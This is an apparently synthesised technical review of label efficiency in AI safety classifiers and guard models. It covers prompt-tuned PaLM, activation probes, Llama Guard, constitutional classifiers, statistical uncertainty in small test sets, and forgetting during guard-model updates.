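Given about 80 labels, a strong general model can match an older classifier trained on tens of thousands, provided that half of the 80 are violations. More labels still help, often up to a few thousand. It is less clear whether earlier safety training reduces the number of labels needed. In one comparison with 15 labels, a small general model was at least as good as two safety-tuned ones at separating safe from unsafe prompts, but worse at naming the kind of harm.

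### Eighty labels and a very large model

Mozes, Hoffmann and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Agile Text Classifiers for Everyone*, wanted classifiers that a small team could train on its own labels within a day and retrain whenever its policy changed. They used prompt tuning, a very light form of parameter-efficient tuning that places a few artificial "tokens" (lists of numbers rather than words) in front of the text and adjusts only those. For PaLM 62B, a Google model with 62 billion parameters, ten tokens of 8,192 numbers each make 81,920 trainable numbers, or about one for every 750,000 parameters in the model.

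The team tried between 10 and 2,000 training examples on seven datasets with 15 sets of labels. Five sets concern offensive remarks in dialogue, seven concern comments on a news site (whether they are hostile, sarcastic and so on), and three concern whether an answer to a controversial question is neutral and well explained. These are average scores for the tasks that have a published BERT result:

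| Model | Labels | Three dialogue datasets (F1) | Seven comment labels (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fully fine-tuned | 24,000 or more | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| PaLM 62B, examples in the prompt | 6 or 12 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 80 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| PaLM 62B, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 80 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| T5 XXL, prompt-tuned | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

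With 80 labels, PaLM matched BERT, an older system, on average, but it did worse on three of the seven comment categories, including dismissive comments (0.74 against 0.82). Increasing the number of labels to 2,000 improved all of PaLM's dialogue and comment scores.

The figure of 80 also leaves out some of the work. Half of the training examples were violations, but only 2.1% to 7.5% of the news comments were, depending on the label. Someone reading comments at random would have to read about 1,900 to find 40 examples of the rarest kind, generalisations. Mozes and colleagues used another 500 labelled examples in each dialogue and comment task to choose the best point in training.

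T5 XXL, another Google model, has 11 billion parameters. With 2,000 labels, it did worse on the comments than PaLM did with 80, so the label multiplier for the stronger starting model would be more than 25. Mozes and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models need far fewer labels.

Part of the gap probably comes from the training settings. Both models made 20 passes through the data, but PaLM processed 4 examples per update and T5 processed 32. With 80 labelled examples, PaLM made 400 updates and T5 made about 60. On the dataset of neutral answers, both models made 1,000 updates, and T5 with 80 labelled examples equalled PaLM on two of the three labels and trailed on the third (0.76 against 0.88). Mozes and colleagues suggest that this task was easier or its labels better, but the equal number of updates would also explain the result.

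### Five labels for a new rule

When a new slur or type of attack appears, a team may have only a few examples. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned PaLM 62B on four rules, then gave it five random examples of a fifth. They did this with two datasets. In one, the model rates everyday behaviour from very bad to very good, and the rules are moral themes such as fairness and loyalty. In the other, it looks for five kinds of toxicity in Wikipedia comments.

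Five examples alone changed little. Their method, DAPT, uses the five to search the old training data for the 100 most similar examples, for instance those that share the most words, and then prompt-tunes the model on all 105. The averages over the five held-out rules were:

| Further training for the new rule | Moral judgement (F1) | Toxicity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9% | 0.73 |
| Five examples | 23.4% | 0.77 |
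| Five, plus 100 random old examples | 24.2% | – |
| Five, plus the 100 most similar old examples | 37.4% | 0.89 |

The retrieved examples closed roughly half of the gap to a classifier trained on all five moral themes, which scored 53.2%. These examples came from the data originally used to fine-tune the model, so the old labels held information about the new rule that ordinary training had not brought out.

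The toxicity results are harder to believe. The original classifier scored only 0.81 on the kinds of toxicity it was trained on, so it is odd that a few examples could raise its score on an unfamiliar kind to 0.89. Overlap between the categories may be part of the reason, since obscene comments are often insulting too. But threats overlap very little with the other four categories, and the score for threats rose just as much, from 0.71 to 0.89.

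### Stopping halfway through a small model

Sawtell, Masterman and colleagues (2024), in *Lightweight Safety Classification Using Pruned Language Models*, got good results from a handful of labels with a model less than a hundredth the size of PaLM. Their method, Layer Enhanced Classification, runs each text through only the first part of a language model and fits a linear probe to the activations at that point. For Qwen 2.5 0.5B, a general chat model with half a billion parameters, each text becomes a list of 896 numbers, and the probe has 897 parameters to learn.

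With 15 labels and 897 unknowns, countless probes fit the training data perfectly. The method chooses among them with a penalty on large weights. The paper calls the probe a logistic regression, but the software it names minimises a squared error:

Σ (y_i − w · h_i − b)² + 10 ‖w‖²

Here y_i is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, w holds the weights and b is a constant. The second term keeps the weights small, so the probe doesn't rely heavily on a chance feature of a few examples.

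Sawtell and colleagues trained a probe on each layer, using between 5 and 3,000 labels. The probe on the twelfth of Qwen's 24 layers reached a weighted F1 (the average over classes, weighted by their size) of 0.82 with 5 labels and 0.87 with 15. GPT-4o, a much larger model, scored 0.82 without any training for the task. The probe on the last layer needed 35 labels to pass GPT-4o. The middle layers may suit a classifier better because the last layers prepare the prediction of the next token.

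The task may have been easier than it sounds, because all the unsafe prompts came from one collection, SALAD, and all the safe ones from another, LMSYS-Chat-1M. A probe could do well by learning the difference in style between test questions written to be harmful and ordinary chat. The team's other task, detecting prompt injection (attempts to make a chatbot depart from its instructions), used a single collection for both classes. On that task, a probe on the middle layer needed 55 labels to beat GPT-4o's score of 0.92, while probes on the first and last layers needed 900 and 1,000.

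### Do safety-tuned models need fewer labels?

The same paper allows a direct comparison between a general starting model and a safety-tuned one, because the team also fitted probes to two versions of Meta's Llama Guard 3. These are the scores with 15 labels, for the best and the last of the three layers reported in detail:

| Model | Safe or unsafe: best layer | Last layer | Seven categories: best layer | Last layer |
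|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B (general) | 0.87 | At most 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Safety training gave no clear advantage in classifying prompts as safe or unsafe, even though both Llama Guard models are larger than Qwen. It did seem to help when the probe had to sort prompts into "safe" and six kinds of harm. This may be because all the harmful prompts came from SALAD, so the probe could not tell the harms apart by style. It needed some representation of the harms themselves, and Meta had trained Llama Guard to name them.

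The lead of about 0.06 is weak evidence, though. Half of the data is safe, so only about seven or eight of the 15 labels cover the six kinds of harm, and the paper reports no error bars. With the largest training sets, Qwen scored 0.82 on the seven categories, the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard scored 0.80, and the larger Llama Guard scored 0.87. The smaller safety-tuned model therefore lost its lead over Qwen, the general model, as the number of labels grew.

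The models differ in more than safety training. Alibaba and Meta pretrained them on different text, and a fixed penalty of 10 constrains the probe's weights more when a model's activations are small. A cleaner test would fit probes to the general Llama model that Meta turned into Llama Guard. On prompt injection, a small encoder tuned to detect such attacks needed 75 labels to outperform GPT-4o, while Qwen needed 55, so specialised training gave no advantage there either.

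These results contrast with Llama Guard's fivefold saving in labels on ToxicChat, where the general model had to learn the answer format from scratch. A probe avoids this disadvantage because it has no answer format to learn.

The safety-tuned models did gain a lot from a few labels. Llama Guard's own verdicts scored 0.65 and 0.71 on the safe-or-unsafe task, but probes on its activations passed 0.80 with 15 labels. The verdicts presumably scored lower because Llama Guard's policy defines "unsafe" differently from the task.

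### Reusing a large model's activations

A company that already runs a large chatbot can train a probe on the activations the chatbot produces anyway. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared such probes with separate classifiers of several sizes in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*. They trained all of the probes and classifiers on about 70,000 machine-written prompts, half of which sought information about biological weapons.

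Their best probe gives each token a score s_t between 0 and 1 and keeps a running average:

e_t = 0.5 s_t + 0.5 e_(t−1)

The running-average probe bases its verdict on the highest value that e_t reaches. This matters in long prompts, where a dangerous passage may be a tiny share of the text. A probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier. The running-average probe performed between separate classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the chatbot. Retraining only the chatbot's last layer did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 25% as much compute as the chatbot.

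Since the number of labels was the same throughout, this saves computation but not labels. The model with one retrained layer did as well as some separate classifiers on the real test, which included unfamiliar attacks, even though its loss was much higher on data like the training set. A team that tested only on such data would have missed how well the model handled the real test. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger starting model generalised better from the same examples.

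In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues report that training a newer probe on more than about a quarter of their conversations did not improve it. They don't give results for smaller amounts, so the probe might have needed even fewer.

They gained more by changing how the probe learned from each label. A label applies to a whole conversation, but the probe judges it token by token, so ordinary training penalises it for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful conversation as harmless. They therefore averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens to get z_t, and weighted the penalty at each position by

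w_t = e^(z_t) / Σ e^(z_j)

where the sum runs over all positions in the conversation. Positions with low scores then count for little, and a confident false alarm counts for a lot. With this weighting and averaging, the probe missed about 1.4% of successful attacks in a set collected from human testers. That was better than a small separate classifier and nearly as good as one built on Claude Haiku 4.5, with all of them set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. The probe did flag more harmless scientific questions.

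### Where more labels stop helping

Reasoning guards write out an explanation before their verdict. Sreedhar and colleagues found that theirs levelled off at about 5,000 examples, but their detailed results suggest that the length of training mattered more than the number of labels. The fourth column below is calculated from their batch size of 32:

| Examples | Passes through the data | F1 | Updates to the model |
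|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.774 | 0 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.746 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.780 | 160 |
| 2,500 | 5 | 0.828 | 390 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.840 | 780 |
| 500 | 50 | 0.828 | 780 |

Five passes through 500 examples made the model worse. After 50 passes it scored 0.828, the same as with five times as many labels and the usual training. When the number of updates was held at about 780, using ten times as many labels raised the score by only 0.012. A learning curve drawn at a fixed number of passes can make a model seem to need many more labels than it does. It can also exaggerate the benefit of an earlier training stage, as may have happened with Llama Guard.

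Sreedhar and colleagues describe reasoning guards as more data-efficient than ordinary ones, but they trained the ordinary guard only on the full dataset, where it scored 0.832. An ordinary guard given 50 passes through 500 bare labels might also have done well.

The model does seem to learn more from a label that comes with an explanation. A model trained with explanations for half of the examples and bare labels for the rest scored 0.847 even when it gave its verdict without an explanation. On standard tests, a one-sentence explanation of about 15 tokens worked as well as the usual 300 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations after being told the correct label, so a very strong model was helping to train a smaller one.

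At the other end of the scale, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained the guard models in *SafeAtlas-VL* on 1.5 million machine-labelled examples involving images. Average F1 on 11 tests rose as they used more of the data, but the curve flattened between half and all of it. With that many labels, the size of the starting model hardly mattered, as guard models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters ended at 80.5%, 80.4% and 81.2%.

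Their labels have five levels, from clearly safe to clearly unsafe, with the middle levels for cases on which three existing guard models disagreed. Training on all five levels gave an F1 of about 78%, compared with 68% for training on two. The two-level version used only the clearly safe and clearly unsafe examples, so most of the difference may come from leaving out the disputed cases rather than from using fewer levels.

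### How far to trust a result from a small dataset

Suppose a classifier gets 170 of 200 test items right, an accuracy of 0.85. The standard error, which measures how much the figure would typically vary from one random test set to another, is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.85 × 0.15/200) ≈ 0.025

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 0.80 to 0.90. The team would need 800 test items to halve the standard error.

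Testing two classifiers on the same items makes the comparison more precise, because only the items on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose the second classifier gets 176 of 200 items right, including 13 that the first gets wrong, and the first gets 7 right that the second gets wrong. The difference in accuracy is 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.022, so the second classifier's lead could easily be due to chance.

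Google's *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) is a tutorial with a test set of almost exactly this size. It fine-tunes a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with LoRA to recognise hateful YouTube and Reddit comments. The ranges below cover four lengths of training, from 4 to 10 passes:

| Labels | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.78–0.81 |
| 400 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.82–0.85 |
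| 800 | 0.83–0.84 | 0.84–0.88 |

The F1 scores for 200 and 400 labels overlap completely, and only the scores for 800 are clearly different. The test set is too small to conclude that the second 200 labels were useless.

Small samples are a bigger problem when positives are rare. If 5% of 200 test items are violations, there are only 10, and a classifier that catches 8 of them has a recall of 0.80 with a 95% interval from about 0.49 to 0.94. Training sets can also contain too few positives. In the news comments that Mozes and colleagues used, a random sample of 80 would contain fewer than two generalisations on average, and nearly one sample in five would contain none.

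The choice of training examples is another source of error. Balashankar and colleagues deliberately picked unusual sets of five examples for their "harm" rule. When the five closely resembled examples of the old rules, F1 fell from 31.0% without new training to 9.0% after prompt tuning. Adding 100 similar examples through retrieval raised it to only 32.7%. The same method scored 38.4% with random examples, although they describe it as performing equally well in the worst case.

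The variation between training subsets falls quickly as the sample grows. Across four random subsets, the F1 of Sreedhar and colleagues' guard model had a standard deviation of 0.016 with 500 examples and 0.003 with 1,000. For a classifier tested on 200 items, where test sampling alone gives a standard error of 0.025, a training variation of 0.016 would raise the total to about 0.030. With five or ten examples, the variation from training can exceed the error from test sampling, so a single run is very weak evidence of performance.

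Researchers can also inflate a score by tuning on the test set. If ten equally good versions of a classifier have scores with independent errors, each with a standard error of 0.025, the highest score will be about 0.04 too high. In practice the versions are tested on the same items, so the inflation is usually smaller. Sawtell and colleagues tried every layer of each model without a separate validation set, so their best-layer scores are probably somewhat too high. The F1 of 0.80 for 200 labels in Google's tutorial is the best result from four training lengths.

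Cunningham and colleagues also used test data to set the weights for combining a probe with a separate classifier, though equal weights did nearly as well. Mozes and colleagues gave this advantage to a competing system, Perspective API, by reporting its best result over all thresholds and categories.

### What zero labels can do

A model that reads a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, needs no labels for that policy. Its modest scores in OpenAI's tests suggest that reading a policy does not yet reliably replace training on labels for it.

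Skill at applying a policy seems to be partly separate from knowledge of ordinary safety rules. Sreedhar and colleagues tested models on two sets of custom policies, DynaGuard and CoSA. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged an F1 of 0.788 on them. A model of the same size trained to reason by copying DeepSeek-R1, with no guard training, averaged 0.836, although it scored lower than Llama on standard safety tests (0.684 against 0.774). WildGuard, which never receives the policy as input, averaged 0.688 despite being trained on a large set of safety labels.

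Training on labels for unrelated rules also helps. The same team added conversations in which each chatbot had its own list of permitted and forbidden topics. This raised the average score on unfamiliar policies from 0.871 to 0.893, with most of the gain on policies that contradict ordinary safety rules. The extra labels had nothing to do with those policies, but they gave the model practice in checking a text against written instructions.

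Another measure of a zero-label model is the number of labels a simpler classifier needs to match it. In Sawtell and colleagues' tests, a classifier using the best layer of Qwen matched GPT-4o with at most 15 labels on the safe-or-unsafe task and about 55 on prompt injection. The labels would be worth buying for a policy that stays the same for months, since the small classifier also costs far less to run, but a team whose policy changes weekly would have to keep replacing them. Reasoning also adds time, and Sreedhar and colleagues' guard took about 2.7 times as long per item when it wrote full explanations.

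A classifier trained without labels still needs them for testing, and when the starting model is strong, testing can require more labels than training. The 200 test items in the example above estimate accuracy only to within 0.05, yet they are more than twice the 80 items that Mozes and colleagues used for training.

Measuring false alarms takes fewer labels than measuring missed violations, because nearly all ordinary traffic is harmless and a person has to check only the messages the classifier flags. But the sample must be large. If a classifier flags none of n harmless messages, the team can be 95% confident only that its false-alarm rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no flags.

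A team with 200 labels can use all of them to both train and test a classifier through cross-validation. It divides them into five groups of 40, trains on four groups, tests on the fifth, and repeats this until it has tested on every group. It can then compare the trained classifier with a policy-reading model on all 200 items, as long as it doesn't use those test results to choose the layer, the threshold or the wording of the policy.

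## When does an earlier stage stop helping or do harm?

An earlier stage usually stops helping because there are enough labels to make it redundant, which does no harm. Harm is rarer. Pretraining can make very small models worse, and long pretraining can make a model fragile. Old pretraining data lowers scores on new text, and a careless update can erase what a guard model has already learned. For a team with a few hundred labels, old pretraining data and careless updates are probably the bigger risks.

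### Ossification

In the text-to-Python experiments behind the transfer scaling law, pretraining on English could hurt when there was a lot of Python data. Models with about 1 million parameters and more than 100 million characters of Python did better starting from random weights than from weights pretrained on English. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seem to harden and adapt poorly.

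To define "plenty", they estimated D(N), the amount of Python at which a model with N parameters gets within about 1% of the loss it would reach with unlimited Python. Below a tenth of D(N), pretraining helps in the same way as extra data. Near D(N), pretrained small models perform as if they had less data, and they didn't catch up with models trained from scratch even with 10 or 100 times D(N).

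One interpretation is that the English training gave the model a bad starting point from which it had trouble recovering. Better training settings might have helped. The experiments used settings chosen for training on text from scratch, with no attempt to adjust them to fix the problem.

They also warn that large models may behave differently, and there are two good reasons to expect this. A larger model needs more target data before it stops improving, so pretraining becomes harmful only at a larger amount of target data. A larger model also has more capacity relative to its pretraining data. The English corpus had 24 billion characters, which is 24,000 per parameter for a 1-million-parameter model but only 24 per parameter for a 1-billion-parameter one.

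Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, directly tested the effect of spare capacity. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters mostly on English, then fine-tuned them on Spanish. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 could not, because it had little spare capacity left. Even the models with little spare capacity reached the target score in Spanish if the team let them forget English. A lack of capacity therefore doesn't fully explain ossification, in which the model does worse on the new task itself.

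Ossification is unlikely to affect current guard models. The harmful range began at roughly 100 characters of target text per parameter. GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, so it would need 30 billion characters to reach that range, or about 350,000 in each of its 86,759 training samples. The ratio may well change with model size and may not carry over to labels, but GLiGuard's training data falls far below it.

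### Old pretraining data

Longpre and colleagues pretrained four models on versions of the C4 web corpus that stopped at 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They fine-tuned each model on five tasks whose training and test data are split by year, and tested every combination. The table shows the average loss in score for each year of mismatch with the test data:

| Task | Fine-tuning data a year off (1.5 billion parameters) | Pretraining data a year off (1.5 billion) | Pretraining data a year off (20 million) |
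|---|---|---|---|
| News: identify the publisher | 5.63 | 0.59 | 0.02 |
| News: write a summary | 2.91 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Twitter: political affiliation | 4.93 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Twitter: type of entity | 0.53 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Science: where a paper appeared | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Average | 2.84 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

On average, a year's mismatch in the fine-tuning data lowered the larger model's performance about seven times as much as a year's mismatch in the pretraining data. A team with a limited budget should therefore replace old labels before an old pretrained model. But the loss from mismatched pretraining persisted even after the models were fine-tuned on the full training set from the right period.

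The 2022 model did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years, while the older models did worse on recent tests, so the effect does not come only from newer web text being better or worse in general. Performance dropped more when the test data were newer than the pretraining data, as is normal for a moderation model in use.

None of the five tasks was moderation, where the loss could be larger because abusive language changes quickly and often on purpose. Senarath and Purohit (2025), in *Knowledge-guided Continual Learning for Behavioral Analytics Systems*, cite the rise in anti-Asian hate speech during the Covid-19 pandemic and users who change their wording to evade detection. Another of their examples is "Oreo", which usually means a biscuit but can be a racial insult. If the pretraining text included both uses, the model needs labels only to learn that the policy bans the insult.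 If it included only the biscuit, the model also has to learn the insult from the labels, and a new term may have only a handful. This is a reason to expect stale pretraining to raise the number of labels needed, but Longpre and colleagues did not vary the number of labels.

Continued pretraining on recent posts might fix the problem without any labels, though the paper did not test it. Switching to a model with a newer web corpus has a small drawback, because later crawls contained slightly less toxic text, and the paper's other experiments found that less exposure to toxic text made models worse at recognising it.

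The loss also depends on model size. The 20-million-parameter model lost almost nothing on average, perhaps because it was too small to learn much about any particular year. BERT has 110 million parameters, which is between the two sizes tested, so its age may matter less than the 0.41 figure suggests.

Test sets also go out of date. Many hate-speech benchmarks consist of tweets from the 2010s, so they may slightly favour BERT, released in 2018, over an encoder pretrained on recent text.

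### Can a model have too much pretraining?

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, compared pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After fine-tuning on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science test. They call this catastrophic overtraining. They didn't find it in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, which is far fewer tokens per parameter.

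Their explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to any change in its weights. Even random noise of a fixed size did more damage to models that had trained for longer. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, express the idea with an approximation:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ ‖Δ‖² κ

Here ‖Δ‖ is the distance that fine-tuning moves the weights, and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. The same move raises the loss much more in a narrow valley, where κ is large, than in a wide one. The increase is proportional to κ and to the square of the distance, so moving the weights twice as far quadruples it. The approximation holds for small moves from a model that has nearly finished learning.

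Researchers disagree about what narrows the valley. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) suggests that the main cause is the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update. Developers usually lower it towards the end of pretraining. In SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, sensitivity stayed flat while the learning rate was constant and rose sharply when the rate fell. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point.

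Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. The number of tokens may matter too. Springer and colleagues also pretrained small models from scratch and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run, and the longer runs still produced more sensitive models. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of more tokens from the effect of low learning rates.

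Watts and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the 2025 paper, tried to widen the valley. Their method, sharpness-aware minimisation, calculates each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training away from narrow valleys. When a 60-million-parameter model was fine-tuned on code, the method reduced the rise in pretraining loss from 0.5 to 0.1. Using it only for the last 50 billion tokens of a 1-billion-parameter model's training reduced forgetting after fine-tuning on mathematics by 31% and the damage from 4-bit quantisation by 40%. Quantisation saves memory by storing the weights less precisely, which is attractive for a guard model that screens every message.

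Most of this work measures the loss of general abilities, such as recalling science facts, which a safety classifier may not need to catch threats. Springer and colleagues report more relevant results from fine-tuning small models on three classification tasks. The models had about 30 million parameters and were pretrained on as many as 128 billion tokens, or more than 4,000 per parameter. Even with the best learning rate for each model, very long pretraining eventually made them worse at sorting questions by type and at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not at classifying film reviews.

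That ratio is no longer extreme. According to Marek and colleagues, developers now train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheap to run. A guard model built on one of these could be fragile. The simplest precaution is a lower learning rate in fine-tuning. Rofin and colleagues found that models fine-tuned at lower rates kept more of their general abilities at the same training loss, but they did not compare performance on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

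The break between pretraining and fine-tuning may itself do harm. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (Kotha and Liang, 2026) compares the standard method, which finishes pretraining and then restarts the optimiser and learning-rate schedule, with a single continuous schedule that saves the target data for the end, when the learning rate falls. For models with 150 million parameters, the standard method would need 2.8 times as much target data to match the continuous schedule on following instructions, 6.4 times as much on mathematics and 9.9 times as much on code. Kotha and Liang therefore ask developers to release checkpoints from before the learning rate falls. They measured loss on text, so these multipliers don't carry over to moderation labels.

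### When a guard model forgets

Operators usually fine-tune a safety classifier after its release to handle a new policy, a new kind of attack or the needs of a particular business. Each round of training can erase some of what the classifier learned in earlier rounds.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless examples of ordinary instructions and answers. Afterwards, the models' activations generally separated harmful prompts from harmless ones less well, and one model seemed to lose the distinction completely.

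The size of the effect is uncertain. The main behavioural test used only 20 harmful prompts and searched the replies for refusal words, although a guard model is supposed to give a verdict, not a refusal. Llama Guard "refused" 5% of the prompts before the extra training and 15% after it. In the model that seemed to collapse, the measured distance between harmful and harmless prompts was exactly zero, which could also mean that the training run failed. Training on 2,000 examples of answering questions would also teach any classifier to answer questions. The experiment shows that harmless data can damage a guard model, but not how much damage an ordinary policy update would do.

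Updates that keep the model classifying text seem much safer. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guard model whose F1 on familiar prompts stayed within about 0.4% of its starting value as it trained repeatedly on new kinds of attack. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that a small commercial guard model kept its general screening ability through six rounds of updates. Several of these researchers worked at the company that sells the model. For each new category of harm, they also generated harmless examples on the same topic so that the model could not simply learn to flag the topic. For gambling, the harmless examples included advice against it, and the harmful ones included requests for help with it.

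Parameter-efficient tuning does not reliably protect a model. *AdaptiveGuard* used LoRA, but so did Hossain and colleagues, whose models deteriorated. In one of Marek and colleagues' experiments, models tuned with LoRA learned less and forgot more than fully fine-tuned models.

The best-supported remedy is replay, which mixes earlier data into the new training. The model then minimises

total loss = loss on new data + λ × loss on old data

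where λ sets how strongly the old data count. Senarath and Purohit use replay for hate-speech classifiers, with a fixed store of old examples divided equally among the tasks learned so far. A store of 1,000 examples holds 500 for each of two tasks but only 100 for each of ten, so protection gets thinner with every update. They stretch the store by swapping words for related ones from Wiktionary, whose volunteers add slang quickly, and found that this beat ordinary replay. *ContiGuard* (2026), which deals with toxic posts disguised to evade detection, also replays stored examples and keeps the model's internal representation of them close to the old one.

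A team that no longer has the old labels can use the old model's predictions instead. Marek and colleagues penalise the new model when its predictions on old text drift from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a classifier with two verdicts, it would be

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

where p is the old model's probability of a violation and q is the new model's. If the old model gave a threat 0.90 and the new one gives it 0.85, the penalty is 0.01. If the new one gives it 0.60, the penalty is 0.23. This needs text but no labels, although it preserves the old model's mistakes along with its knowledge. Marek and colleagues tested the penalty on language models, where it nearly eliminated forgetting, and not on guard models. The text did not have to be the original training data. Text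 from another developer's corpus, or text that the model had written itself, worked about as well.

Replay can even reduce the amount of target data needed. Kotha and Liang found that mixing general web text into fine-tuning helped as much as having 1.09 to 1.87 times the target data, depending on the task. The benefit was greatest when pretraining had included none of the target data, and disappeared when it had included three quarters of it. Replay might therefore save some labels for a policy about a new form of abuse, which pretraining has barely covered, but nobody seems to have tested this. Replay also requires more computation, since a mixture that is half old text takes twice as many training steps.

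To detect forgetting, the team has to rerun the tests for the old categories after every update. F1 can also fall only because the classifier needs a new threshold, as in Apple's experiment with synthetic data.

Some developers avoid the problem by leaving the existing weights unchanged. *LiSA* (2026) turns occasional user reports into reusable guidance for a guard model that is never retrained. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* proposes sending each text to one of several specialised guards, so that developers can handle a new threat by adding a specialist instead of changing a shared model.
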